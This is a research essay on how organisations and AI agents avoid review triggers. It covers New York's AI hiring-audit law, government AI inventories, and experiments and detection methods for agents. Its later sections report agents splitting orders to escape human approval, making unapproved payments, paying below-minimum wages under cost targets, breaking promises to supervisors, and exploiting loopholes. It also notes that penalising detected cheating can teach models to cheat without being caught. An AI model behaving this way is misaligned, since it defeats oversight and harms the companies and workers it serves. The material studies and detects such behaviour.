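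The interviews in *Null Compliance* show that some of the missing audits are breaches. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a system that the law covered and then declined to publish it. Such a client had nothing to gain from arguing about how much weight the system carried in its decisions. It probably feared that the audit would help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, which could cost far more than the city's fines.

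### A numerical cutoff in the published results

Employers have this fear because of the impact ratio, a number in the audits that compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 40/50, or 0.8. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. New York's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply with it.

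Only nine of the 386 ratios in *Null Compliance* were below 0.8. In the later collection, 53 per cent of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The difference is smaller than it looks, because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios and is included in the 53 per cent if any one of them is below 0.8.

Gerchick and colleagues published their data, so a researcher could run a density test at 0.8. The pattern would help to separate two kinds of behaviour:

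- If employers withhold bad audits, there will be too few ratios just below 0.8 but no pile-up just above it, because the missing cases have left the data.
- If employers or auditors adjust the data to get a better result, there will be too few just below and too many just above.

Adjusting the data would be easy. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could pick the rows of a client's data that "would give stellar results", though the auditors who raised this said they would never do it.

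The test would need to account for several problems. Ratios from the same audit are related, so 386 ratios carry much less information than 386 separate audits would. Several employers' reports also seem to repeat results from the same analysis, and a researcher should count those once. In small groups, ratios of exactly 0.8 are common by chance. Finally, 83 per cent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In the worst case, where all of those applicants belonged to the group in question, 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8. If they resembled the other applicants, the figure would be 28 per cent.

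Even a clear jump at 0.8 would only be evidence about what employers publish once they accept that Local Law 144 applies. The four-fifths rule doesn't determine whether the law applies, so the test can't detect an employer that has moved its tool outside the law's scope.

### The State Comptroller's audit

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the Comptroller's December 2025 report. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. Some companies may account for more than one of these, and nobody has ruled that any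 of them was a violation.

The numbers suggest that the city's reviews missed a lot, but they say very little about gaming. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the 32 companies came from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with published audits. The 17 issues concerned the quality of those audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting. An employer that had rewritten its weights and stopped publishing would not have been on the lists. (Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.)

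The Comptroller also tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 hotline. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. In September 2024 the department told Columbia News Service that it had received no complaints about the law. Because complaints may not reach the department, their absence doesn't rule out any explanation. Fixing the hotline would help only partly, because applicants usually don't know whether software scored them, let alone how much weight the score had.

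The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools where appropriate. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Those steps are the most likely to identify an employer that has quietly decided the law no longer applies to it.

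Anyone citing the audit should go to the original, which *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) identifies as Audit Report 2024-N-6.

### Enforcement in 2026

The department has since become more active. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a note to clients from 17 November, covers the first ten months of the new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The department has more money and staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, and algorithmic decision-making is among its early priorities. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated employment tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's AI strategy stressed enforcing existing laws.

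These are signs of capacity and intent, but they don't show that the city has started bringing cases under the hiring law. As of June 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action. Timko and Schmidt, summarising the Comptroller's findings, describe such actions as rare.

Stricter enforcement would also help researchers, because employers that had ignored the law would have more reason to publish audits or restructure. If many long-standing users of scoring tools start posting audits in 2027, they were probably in breach before. If they adopt equal weights instead, researchers can check whether the same applicants still get interviews.

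### Governments that classify their own systems

Public agencies often have to list their AI systems and say which ones are risky. Because the agencies choose the labels themselves, their lists show how organisations classify systems when they would rather avoid extra duties. Outsiders can compare these lists with other public documents, which they can seldom do with private employers.

California's first inventory is the most striking case. A 2023 state law required the Department of Technology to list every "high-risk automated decision system" in state agencies, meaning one that assists or replaces human decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. In May 2025, Khari Johnson reported in CalMatters, a news site, that the department had asked nearly 200 state bodies and listed no high-risk systems. Yet the prison system used software scores to predict whether people would reoffend,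 and at the end of 2020 the unemployment agency suspended 1.1 million claims that software had flagged as suspicious, about 600,000 of which turned out to be legitimate.

The prison scores are hard to reconcile with a count of zero, because the definition includes criminal justice and covers tools that only assist a decision. The unemployment case is weaker evidence, since the agency may have stopped using that software before the inventory. The department's technology chief told CalMatters that it relied on agencies to report accurately, so the zero is weak evidence that agencies use no covered systems. Nobody has shown that an agency *changed* a system to keep it off the list, so the zero isn't evidence of gaming in the strict sense either. The agencies may have read the definition narrowly or filled in the form carelessly.

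The US federal government uses a trigger similar to those in the hiring laws. Under an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, a use of AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as people's rights, safety or access to services. An agency can therefore argue that the principal basis was an official's judgement, just as an employer can argue that it was a recruiter's.

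The inventory published in December 2024 listed more than 1,700 uses, of which 227, about 13 per cent, had an earlier label for uses that affect rights or safety. A different percentage in a later edition could come from the new definition, so it would not in itself be a sign of avoidance. The inventories also leave out intelligence agencies and individual systems at the Defense Department. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate entries at 15 of the 20 agencies whose inventories it checked.

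Unlike New York's law, the 2025 reporting form lets an agency dispute the memorandum's list of uses presumed to be high-impact, by marking a use as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. An agency that gives this answer is using the system and knows about the rule. A researcher could collect these entries, read the agencies' reasons, and look for repeated phrases, such as "a human makes the final decision". Each entry containing such a phrase would be a candidate for the tests of human review described above.

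New York State has similar gaps. It defines AI broadly, as any machine-based system that directly affects the public by making predictions, recommendations or decisions, but New York Focus found several high-profile programs missing from its first inventory. In a separate audit of state agencies, the Comptroller found that the Department of Motor Vehicles had exempted its facial recognition system from its own AI review. The state's guidelines clearly defined such systems as AI, according to *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight Across New York State* by BABL AI, which sells audits. This is a documented case of an organisation excusing its own system, though again by misclassifying it rather than redesigning it.

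New York City relies on its agencies in the same way. According to City & State (2026), the Comptroller found that agencies reported their own tools and that some of the city's risk assessments were still voluntary.

### Early classifications under the EU AI Act

Developers' claims to the exemption in the EU's AI Act could eventually provide similar evidence, but the Commission has proposed deleting the duty to register those claims. Without registration, outsiders would be unable to count them.

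Two German-led studies from before the Act passed suggest how much room there is to argue over which systems are high-risk. In a 2022 survey of 113 European AI start-ups by the appliedAI Initiative, a third expected their systems to be high-risk, while the Commission had assumed 5 to 15 per cent. The following year appliedAI assessed 106 business uses of AI. It classed 18 per cent as high-risk and 42 per cent as low-risk, and could not decide about the other 40 per cent.

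The start-ups had little reason to understate their risk in 2022, since they had no duties to avoid yet and might have hoped that high numbers would lead to a softer law. Both studies also used drafts, and the final text has exemptions that the original proposal did not. Even so, if specialists with no stake in the answer can't classify 40 per cent of systems, a company that claims the lighter category for one of them may be sincere, and an investigator will need more than the claim itself to show otherwise.

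### A design for a first study

None of the studies and audits described here measures bunching at the trigger of an AI decision rule or identifies an employer that took itself outside Local Law 144 on paper while its software kept choosing whom to interview. The direct evidence from New York consists of a few dozen published reports, 26 replies to an email, interviews with auditors, and what a handful of lawyers and critics told reporters. It shows that publication is rare, that some employers gave up the tools and that others withheld audits they were required to publish, but not how common gaming is.

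A study that could show this would need four things.

The researchers should draw the study population from the customer lists of several vendors of scoring software, rather than from employers' websites, so that every employer in the study is known to have had a tool. The main group is employers that once gave the score more weight than any other factor for New York jobs and later stopped doing so. Switching the tool off counts as a redesign, and keeping the old weights without publishing an audit counts as a likely breach.

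The researchers need to request each employer's dated hiring policies, the software's settings, and the scores and interview decisions for past applicants. The earliest records should date from before the law passed in December 2021. The researchers also need a sample of files for second readers to judge without seeing the score.

The comparison group would be employers that use the same vendors but have no New York jobs, matched by industry and size. This would show how hiring changed where the law did not apply.

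The researchers should decide what result would count against gaming before they see the data. Suppose 78 per cent of interviews went to the software's top scorers before the change, and second readers who can't see the score would give those applicants 50 per cent. An honest redesign that removed the score's influence would lower the share by about 28 points, while gaming would leave it almost unchanged. If the share fell by 25 points more than in the comparison group, gaming would be a poor explanation for most of the changes.

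With 60 employers in each group, and changes that typically vary by 15 points between employers, the margin of error would be about 5 points. That is small enough to distinguish a fall of 25 points from a fall of 2. A fall of 14 would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that every employer halved the score's influence or that half of them removed it and half did nothing. The researchers should therefore publish the spread of results across employers as well as the average.

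The hardest part is getting the records. According to WilmerHale, the city's commissioner can issue subpoenas, so the department could request the records for an investigation. Academics would depend on volunteers, and an employer that had rewritten its weights to escape an audit would be unlikely to volunteer. Finding no gaming among volunteers would therefore be weak evidence about other employers, though it would be hard to dismiss a study that found a lot of it.

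## Judging whether an AI agent will learn to avoid a trigger

It should be easier to find out whether AI agents learn to stay below a trigger than whether employers do, because a developer can train the same agent several times under different limits and compare the results. Nobody seems to have published that experiment for the language-model agents that companies now use. Other experiments cover parts of the question, and simple arithmetic shows when avoidance would benefit the agent.

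### How training can favour avoidance

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts many tasks, an automated grader gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. If tripping a trigger leads to delay or refusal, attempts that trip it score lower on average, so the agent learns to trip it less often.

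In a made-up example, an agent earns a reward of 1 for completing a task of size 1,000, such as a $1,000 purchase, and a person reviews anything of size 500 or more. The reviewer approves 90 per cent of tasks, and the delay subtracts 0.2 from the agent's reward whether or not she approves. The agent could avoid review by splitting the task into three parts, but each extra part subtracts 0.05 from the reward. Two parts wouldn't be enough, because at least one would be 500 or more.

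If the agent does the task in one piece, it earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.7 on average. If it splits the task into three parts, it earns 1 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.9, because nobody reviews them. If the trigger counts the day's total instead, the three parts go to review and the agent earns 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.6.

| How the agent does the task | Trigger counts each part | Trigger counts the daily total |
|---|---|---|
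| Whole | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| In three parts | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Under a daily total, the agent might still spread the parts over three days, but only if the wait costs it less than 0.2.

Review costs the agent 0.3 altogether, 0.2 through delay and 0.1 through refusals. Splitting a task pays when it costs less than that:

(n − 1) × c < d + (1 − a)

Here n is the number of parts, c the penalty for each extra part, d the penalty for delay and a the chance of approval. With these figures, the agent gains from splitting a task into up to six parts, since five extra parts carry a total penalty of 0.25. If tasks of every size earn the same reward, the agent gains by splitting those from 500 to just under 3,000 and does better to send larger ones to review. An investigator should therefore expect avoidance mostly in tasks moderately above the limit.

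Training can only reinforce what an agent sometimes does. Suppose an agent splits 1 task in 100 at first, perhaps by accident, and each round of training multiplies the odds of splitting by 1.1. It will split half its tasks after about 48 rounds and 99 in 100 after about 96. If it never splits a task, the odds stay at zero.

An agent can learn to avoid the trigger without intending to deceive, or even having any information about the limit, because a habit of placing small orders earns the same reward as a plan to escape the reviewer.

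The reward doesn't have to depend on order size either. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a program that chose among 16 actions in each of 512 situations. The reward depended on a hidden quality of each action, and not on a separate trait that was correlated with quality. Training made the trait more common when it went with high quality and less common when it went with low quality. The purchasing agent in the opening section, which was rewarded for speed, could learn to favour small orders in the same way. The program was far simpler than a purchasing agent, so the result illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how strong it would be in practice.

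### Three routes to the same behaviour

Many companies rent a finished model and never train it on their own purchasing system. Their agents can still start splitting orders, because training is only one of three ways this behavior can arise.

An agent can read the limit in its instructions and work out that smaller orders avoid it. It needs a goal that conflicts with the limit, such as completing every order by the end of the day, but it doesn't need to have been reviewed before.

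A company can also end up with agents that avoid a trigger through its choice of which agents to keep. Suppose it tries ten versions of a purchasing agent with differently worded instructions. Eight send large orders for approval and cause 40 reviews a week each, while two happen to split orders and cause 5 each. The managers are tired of reviews, so they keep those two. Every agent in use now splits orders, although none of them learned to. A manager could get the same result faster by adding "avoid unnecessary approvals" to the instructions.

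| Route | What produces the split orders | What would probably stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Unreviewed orders earned more reward | Retraining with a reward that doesn't penalise review |
| Reasoning from a rule | The instructions contain a limit and a goal that conflicts with it | Telling the agent that related orders count together |
| Selection or prompting by the deployer | The company prefers agents that cause fewer reviews | Judging agents by something other than the number of reviews |

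How the agent came to avoid the limit affects how it responds when the company changes it. An agent that reasons from its instructions should adjust as soon as the limit in them changes from $500 to $800. One that learned in training to keep orders under $500 may keep doing so, because it has had no chance to learn that $700 orders now go through. So orders that stay under $500 after the change don't rule out avoidance learned in training.

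Some agents keep notes between tasks, so they can learn to avoid a trigger without being retrained. For example, an agent that records that a $900 order took a day and two $450 orders took a minute can split a similar order the following week.

### Obeying a limit or defeating its purpose

An agent that stays under a spending limit is often doing what the company wanted. Suppose it needs a computer, the model it would normally buy costs $900, and orders of $500 or more need approval. Buying a $480 computer that does the job obeys the limit, but buying the $900 computer as two $450 orders, one for the machine and one for its parts, defeats the limit's purpose. Both appear in the log as purchases just under $500, so a reviewer has to check what the company ended up buying to tell them apart.

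Suppose that, in the worked example, the 10 per cent of tasks that the reviewer refuses would each have cost the company 3, for instance because the supplier was fraudulent. With splitting, the company gets 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 − 0.1 = 0.5 per task on average, compared with 0.7 under review. The agent still earns 0.9, because its reward doesn't include the losses. But if the refused tasks would have been as useful as the rest, the company would be better off without the review, and the limit may be too low.

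### Simulated taxpayers

The clearest case of software learning from reward alone to avoid a rule comes from a simulation in *The AI Economist* (2020). Simulated workers earned income over ten tax periods while another program set their taxes. The workers learned to alternate between high and low incomes, which lowered their average tax rate.

This happened under tax schedules with lower rates at the top. Suppose a worker pays 40 per cent on the first 100 of income in each period and 10 per cent on the rest. Earning 100 in each of two periods costs 80 in tax, while earning 200 in one and nothing in the other costs 50.

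Nobody had told the workers to avoid tax, so this is good evidence for the training route. It is weaker evidence that an agent would learn to avoid review, because the workers were simple programs, not language models, and they faced changing tax rates rather than a trigger that brought a delay or a refusal. They also concentrated their income instead of splitting it. The tax system remained effective overall despite the avoidance.

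### Models that read an ambiguous rule

For the second route, reasoning from a rule, the best evidence comes from *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025). Choi and colleagues gave language models a goal and an ambiguous request that conflicted with it. In one test, the model had a stock of objects, such as gold rings, and had to comply with requests while keeping as many as possible. When a user asked for "some", Llama-3.1-70B gave away exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials, and the size of its stock, which went up to 10,000, made no difference. When asked separately what the user wanted, the model always answered more than one, so it hadn't misunderstood the request.

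Another test used tax rules with two possible readings. For example, one rule could tax anyone who "lives in Texas and is married or has donated to charity" at 30 per cent and everyone else at 10 per cent. An unmarried donor in New York pays 30 per cent if the donation is enough by itself, but 10 per cent if living in Texas is always required. Choi and colleagues also ran each case with the percentages swapped, so a model that always read the rule the same way would choose the lower tax in exactly half the cases. The larger models and the commercial ones tended to choose the reading that gave the lower tax, though none did so every time.

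The tax result is weaker evidence than the one about "some", because many of the models' answers described the government as preferring that people pay less. Those models may not have been treating the task as working against anyone. A card game with the same kind of rule avoided this problem, and the stronger models again leaned towards the reading that benefited them more.

When a rule had only one reading, the larger models nearly always followed it. GPT-4o did so in over 99 per cent of the unambiguous tax cases. This suggests that an agent is more likely to exploit a phrase such as "significant purchase" than a clear limit of $500. But each test was a single exchange with no consequences, the prompt stated the goal, and the models are now old. Several models trained to reason at length generally didn't use the loopholes, so greater reasoning ability didn't always lead to more exploitation.

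### Spending and approval limits

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, came closest to testing split payments. Five customer-service agents with different roles dealt with the same customer in turn. Each could approve up to $20 in compensation and had to ask a finance agent for more. A shared cap limited the customer's total to $40, so three payments of $20 would break the cap without any of them needing the finance agent's approval.

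Ma and colleagues ran this six times with each of ten models. In 47 of the 60 runs, payments that were individually permitted added up to more than the cap. This happened at least once with every model. It happened in a third of the runs with GPT-5.6 Terra and in every run with several other models. When the agents were under more pressure to perform, they paid out more and checked the customer's payment history less often.

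The agents may have produced what looks like splitting without trying to avoid the finance review. Each agent handled only part of the case, and one that doesn't check the history can break a shared cap through carelessness. The runs don't show that any agent chose a smaller payment to avoid the review. One test would be to make the review instant. If the agents then asked for larger payments, the delay had been influencing them. The experiment also used models whose training was already finished, so it couldn't show whether they would learn to avoid review.

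After Ma and colleagues changed the workflow, none of 20 new runs exceeded the cap. They tested the change with only one model, and a true failure rate of 14 per cent would still produce no failures in 20 runs about 5 per cent of the time. Even so, the improvement suggests that much of the problem came from how the company had divided the work.

*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested an agent in a junior support role, which the software limited to refunding $500 at a time. When an operator asked for a $1,200 refund, the agent was supposed to pass the request to someone senior. It did so correctly in 48 of 60 trials and didn't complete the handover in three. In the other nine, it issued a partial refund within the limit, though the customer hadn't agreed to accept one.

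Those nine refunds could have been the first step in splitting, since further refunds of $500 and $200 would have made up the $1,200. But the agent issued only one refund in each trial, and an agent trying to help as far as its permissions allowed would have done the same.

When the refund tool had no built-in limit, a refund went through in 54 of 60 trials. An agent that can exceed a limit doesn't need to work around it, just as a company has little reason to restructure when it can safely ignore the law. *Bank-World* (2026) found similar behaviour on banking tasks where agents needed approval for a specific payment and amount. Agents paid without approval or paid a different amount from the one approved in 17 of 64 attempts with Google's Gemini, 13 of 63 with OpenAI's Sol, 11 of 61 with Anthropic's Opus and none of 67 with xAI's Grok. In one attempt, Gemini had approval for only $43,650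 and read that a revised request was still pending, but transferred $51,800, while in another attempt at the same task it waited.

These were breaches of the rule rather than avoidance. Five of Sol's failures were payments $20.47 below the approved amount, which would not have helped it get around the rule.

*SoK* (2026), a review of payments between agents over blockchains, explains why enforced limits may still fail. Permissions that check each transaction separately don't track the total, so a series of valid payments can exceed what the user intended. Several agents could also divide the payments among themselves. *SoK* bases this argument on how such permissions work, not on measurements of what agents do.

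### Legal limits and performance targets

Agents may also face pressure from a target they can't meet lawfully. Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, gave eight models economic jobs with numerical legal limits. One job was to manage investments under a cap on holdings of a risky asset. When the models had a return target and nobody suggested breaking the cap, two broke it in 92 and 94 per cent of the actions they took, and two others in more than 30 per cent. None of the eight broke it when a user directly asked them to.

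In another job, the models set wages over 30 rounds. Ling and colleagues tightened the cost target every ten rounds, until it reached 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum wage of 2,320. All eight models paid lawful wages for the first 20 rounds. In the last ten, five paid illegal wages in 47 to 100 per cent of decisions. In control runs where the target stayed at its first level, no model paid illegal wages.

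Testing an agent only by telling it to break a rule could therefore miss the effect of a demanding target. But Ling and colleagues measured breaches rather than gaming. An agent that paid 2,320 yuan and then charged the worker 120 for a uniform would be gaming the limit, and a check on the wage alone would count it as compliant.

### Whether training makes models follow the grader

If training makes a model reward-seeking, meaning that it looks for whatever the grader rewards, the model may learn more quickly to avoid review when doing so is rewarded. Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a model trying to satisfy the grader behaves just like one trying to satisfy its users, as long as the grader rewards what users want.

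Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of a version on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. A second copy got documents with the two preferences reversed. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool and then decide whether to use it to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

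| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was much more sensitive to what it thought the grader wanted. A second test, on falsifying reports, gave a similar result. The models also followed the grader's preferences on harmless coding style choices more as training went on, though the increase was small or uncertain on some tests.

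A model like the late version might respond strongly if a review trigger lowered its reward. But breaking a promise is different from keeping an order under $500, and a trigger in a company's purchasing system isn't a grader. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. They included documents about an invented EU law on coding style only as a comparison, so the results don't show how models treat real laws.

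The effect may also depend on the model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports a course project that repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this type of training. The effect did not appear. One failed replication on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that all such training produces reward-seekers.

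Variety in training might explain some of the difference between models. A trick that works in one environment gets reinforced only there, while a general strategy of finding out what earns reward gets reinforced in every environment. With 100 equally common environments, the general strategy gets 100 times as much practice as each trick. *Physics of RL* argues from a simplified mathematical model that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even if it is very rare at first. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, gives a more general way to measure which training pressures make a trait spread. It also predicts that, for a given amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments.

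If this applies to triggers, an agent trained on one purchasing system might learn only to keep orders small. An agent trained on many systems with different limits might learn to find the limit and stay under it, even when the limit is new to it. This is an inference from the theory, and nobody has shown that variety in training explains why o3 and Olmo differed.

A developer could try to train the agent to stop splitting orders by penalising every split order that a monitor catches. But penalties for detected cheating can teach a model to cheat in ways that go undetected, as Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*.

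### A direct test

A developer could test the training route by training copies of one agent on the same purchasing tasks under three arrangements, then giving them all the same new orders without mentioning any limit. If agents learn to avoid review, orders of $600 to $700 should show it most clearly:

| Version | Orders that go to review in training | Does review reduce the reward? | Expected splitting of $600–$700 orders |
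|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500 or more | Yes | Common |
| B | $800 or more | Yes | Rare |
| C | $500 or more | No | Rare |

If all three versions split these orders equally often, the limit isn't causing the splitting. If A and C split them often and B doesn't, the agents are responding to the limit even when review has no downside for them, and the developer should look for another cause, such as examples in the training data.

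The number of training runs matters more than the number of test orders, because the agent may discover splitting early in one run and never try it in another. With five runs each of A and B, the chance that the agent would split more often in every A run than in any B run by luck alone is 1 in 252.

The developer could then repeat the test with the limit written into the instructions, and include a copy without the purchasing training. If that copy splits orders only when the instructions include the limit, it is reasoning from the rule. A company that rents a finished model can't run the training part, but it can run this second part on simulated orders before the agent spends real money.

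## Searching agent logs for actions kept below a limit

A company can also look for avoidance in the logs of agents already in use, without retraining them. Suppose a company's purchasing agents need a person's approval for any order of $1,000 or more. The company could compare order sizes under different limits, add up related orders, and check each order's description against what arrived. Nobody seems to have published such a search of real agent logs. The evidence for these steps comes from government purchasing and bank reporting, which are only analogies, and from tests with simulated payments.

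### What to record

The log should record each order's amount, time, purpose and supplier, the limit in force, and the agent that placed the order. It should also keep the requests that a person refused. If a manager refuses a $1,200 order and the agent places two $600 orders ten minutes later, the refused request is the most useful entry in the log.

The purpose field should hold the number of the employee's request or project, which the agent can't edit. If the agent wrote the purpose itself, it might describe two halves of a split order quite differently. Srivastava and Paul (2026) include a similar code in the simulated payment data for *Agentic Commerce Bench*. Without it, they could not tell paying twice for one item from buying the item twice.

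The limit can change while an agent is working. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a buyer who authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then corrects the figure to $10,000 during the negotiation. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. An analyst who knew only the new limit wouldn't think to look for orders just under $20,000, so the log should record both the limit in force and the one the agent last read.

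### Step one: comparing limits assigned at random

Before the agent starts on a purchase request, a computer randomly assigns the request a limit of $1,000 or $1,500. If 4 per cent of orders fall between $900 and $999 when the limit is $1,000, and 1 per cent do when it is $1,500, the excess is 3 percentage points.

An ordinary bunching study has to fit a curve to estimate the normal number of orders in that band. Here the estimate comes from the requests with the $1,500 limit, because random assignment gives both groups the same mix of needs, suppliers and prices, apart from chance differences. If many laptops cost $999, orders for them appear in both groups and cancel out in the comparison.

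With 2,000 orders in each group, the counts are 80 and 20, and the 95 per cent range for the excess is about 2 to 4 percentage points. With 200 in each, the range is about 0 to 6, so the difference could be due to chance.

An excess shows that the agents respond to the limit, but they may be obeying it by buying cheaper things. Suppose 30 requests in every 1,000 would have led to a $1,200 order. The agent could buy a $950 product instead, or split the order into $950 and $250:

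| Per 1,000 requests | Limit of $1,500 | Limit of $1,000, agent buys cheaper products | Limit of $1,000, agent splits orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,030 |
| Orders of $900–$999 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Total spending | $400,000 | $392,500 | $400,000 |

The number of orders is usually the better guide, because spending varies so much from one request to the next.

Someone should review the orders of $1,000 to $1,499 in the higher-limit group afterwards, since they go through without approval. Lowering the limit to $700 for one group would be safer, but orders of $900 to $999 would then need approval in that group, so it would no longer show the normal number of orders in that range. If the agents keep notes between tasks, the company should give each agent a single limit for several weeks, so that habits from one limit don't carry over to the other.

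Colombian law has created something close to this experiment. In a draft paper, *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025) studied about 120,000 contracts that national bodies awarded between 2018 and March 2024. A public body must hold a more complicated auction when a contract's estimated value exceeds a limit that depends on the body's annual budget. In 2019 the limit was about $7,100 for the bodies with the smallest budgets and about $11,000 for the next group. Bodies with budgets just above or below the line between two groups are much alike, so those with the higher limit show roughly what the others would have done without the lower limit.

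The bodies with the lower limit had many more contracts just below it than the comparison group did. The excess equalled 60 per cent of the comparison group's contracts in the range around the limit, and the shortfall just above the limit equalled 57 per cent. Splitting contracts would have increased their total number, so the near match suggests that officials mostly reduced the estimated value of single contracts.

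Each contract also faced a second, higher limit, where the comparison worked less well. The excess there was 27 per cent and the gap 48 per cent, and the comparison group seemed to contain more split contracts than the group under study. The made-up company could have the same problem with a $1,900 order, which needs approval under either limit. An agent might split such orders in both groups, making the difference between the groups too small. The comparison works best for purchases of $1,000 to $1,499, which need approval under only one of the limits.

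If a company can't run an experiment, it can compare orders before and after a change of limit. *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement* (Carril, 2019) makes this comparison for US federal contracts. In 2011, the government raised the limit for simplified purchasing from $100,000 to $150,000, and the spike in contracts just below the old limit moved to just below the new one. During 2011 there were spikes at both, so an analyst should leave out a transition period. The spike also looked almost the same among offices that had signed only one contract with a given firm that year. Those offices can't have split a purchase into several contracts with that firm, which is another sign that a spike below a limit needn't come from splitting.

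### Step two: adding related orders together

An even split escapes step one, because two orders of $600 leave nothing near $1,000. The company should therefore group orders by purpose, supplier and day, and flag any group in which each order is below the limit but the total isn't. These are one day's orders from a single supplier:

| Time | Request | Item | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14 | 301 | Laptop | $640 |
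| 09:16 | 301 | Memory and docking station | $520 |
| 11:40 | 302 | Printer toner | $410 |
| 15:05 | 303 | Desk | $980 |

Grouping only by supplier and day would produce one total of $2,550 and flag the toner as well. Adding the request number leaves one flag, the $1,160 for request 301. A rolling 24-hour window works better than a calendar day, which would separate orders placed at 23:55 and 00:05.

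American banks also have to add up transactions, because they must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. Under eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, several transactions count as one if the bank knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. Splitting up cash to avoid the report is a crime called structuring. The statute, govinfo's *§ 5324. Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, applies to people who act "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rules. Prosecutors once also had to prove that the defendant acted wilfully, which the Supreme Court took to mean knowing that structuring was illegal. According to the Department of Justice, Congress removed that requirement in 1994, so proof of the purpose is now enough.

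If split orders become more common when the limit is lower, a company has enough reason to fix its agents without proving intent.

Grouping orders by purpose can reveal a split that looks harmless when each order is checked alone. Open Contracting Partnership's *Divide and conquer* (2020) describes a €49,000 kitchen renovation at a Spanish air base. Purchases of goods above €15,000 required an open tender, but officials split the job up. An auditor who added up everything bought for the kitchen would have found the full amount.

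Ivars and Olave Cruz had no request numbers, so they looked for contracts of the same type that one body had offered within seven days of each other. The planned durations also had to be within seven days of each other and the values within 30 per cent. They call this method naive because it misses parts with very different values or dates. It would not have connected the $950 and $250 orders in the example above.

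Some flagged groups will be separate purchases, such as chairs for two people on the same project. The company can estimate roughly how many by comparing results under the two randomised limits. Suppose that, for every 1,000 requests, it finds 42 groups totalling $1,000 to $1,499 under the lower limit and 12 under the higher one. Purchases of that size needed no approval under the higher limit, so the agent had no reason to split them to avoid it. Probably, then, about 12 of the 42 groups are ordinary and the other 30 are due to the limit, although the company can't tell from this comparison which groups are which.

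### Step three: checking descriptions against effects

The last step is to compare what the agent wrote with the invoice, the delivery and what the company actually used. If the agent described the memory in request 301 as "spare parts for stock" and a technician installed it in the new laptop that afternoon, the description hid the connection between the two orders.

Software can do much of this checking. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 models 80 payment tasks each, with simulated sellers, and automatically matched each agent's expense report to its payments and deliveries. Of the 960 runs, 175 failed, but an incorrect expense report was the main failure in only 10. The tasks tested budgets and dishonest sellers, so the low number doesn't show how agents describe orders when the wording could help them avoid a review.

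Srivastava and Paul tested a related check on synthetic sessions in which the agent's stated intention contradicted what it did. Their detectors flagged 59 per cent of 46 such sessions. They work for Gordon AI and built the detection software they were testing.

### False alarms

When structuring is rare, even a fairly good detector produces mostly false alarms. Srivastava and Paul's detectors flagged 53 per cent (plus or minus 19 points) of 30 synthetic sessions that contained structuring, and 6.5 per cent of clean sessions. If 1 session in 100 contained structuring, the detectors would produce 53 correct flags and about 644 false ones in 10,000 sessions.

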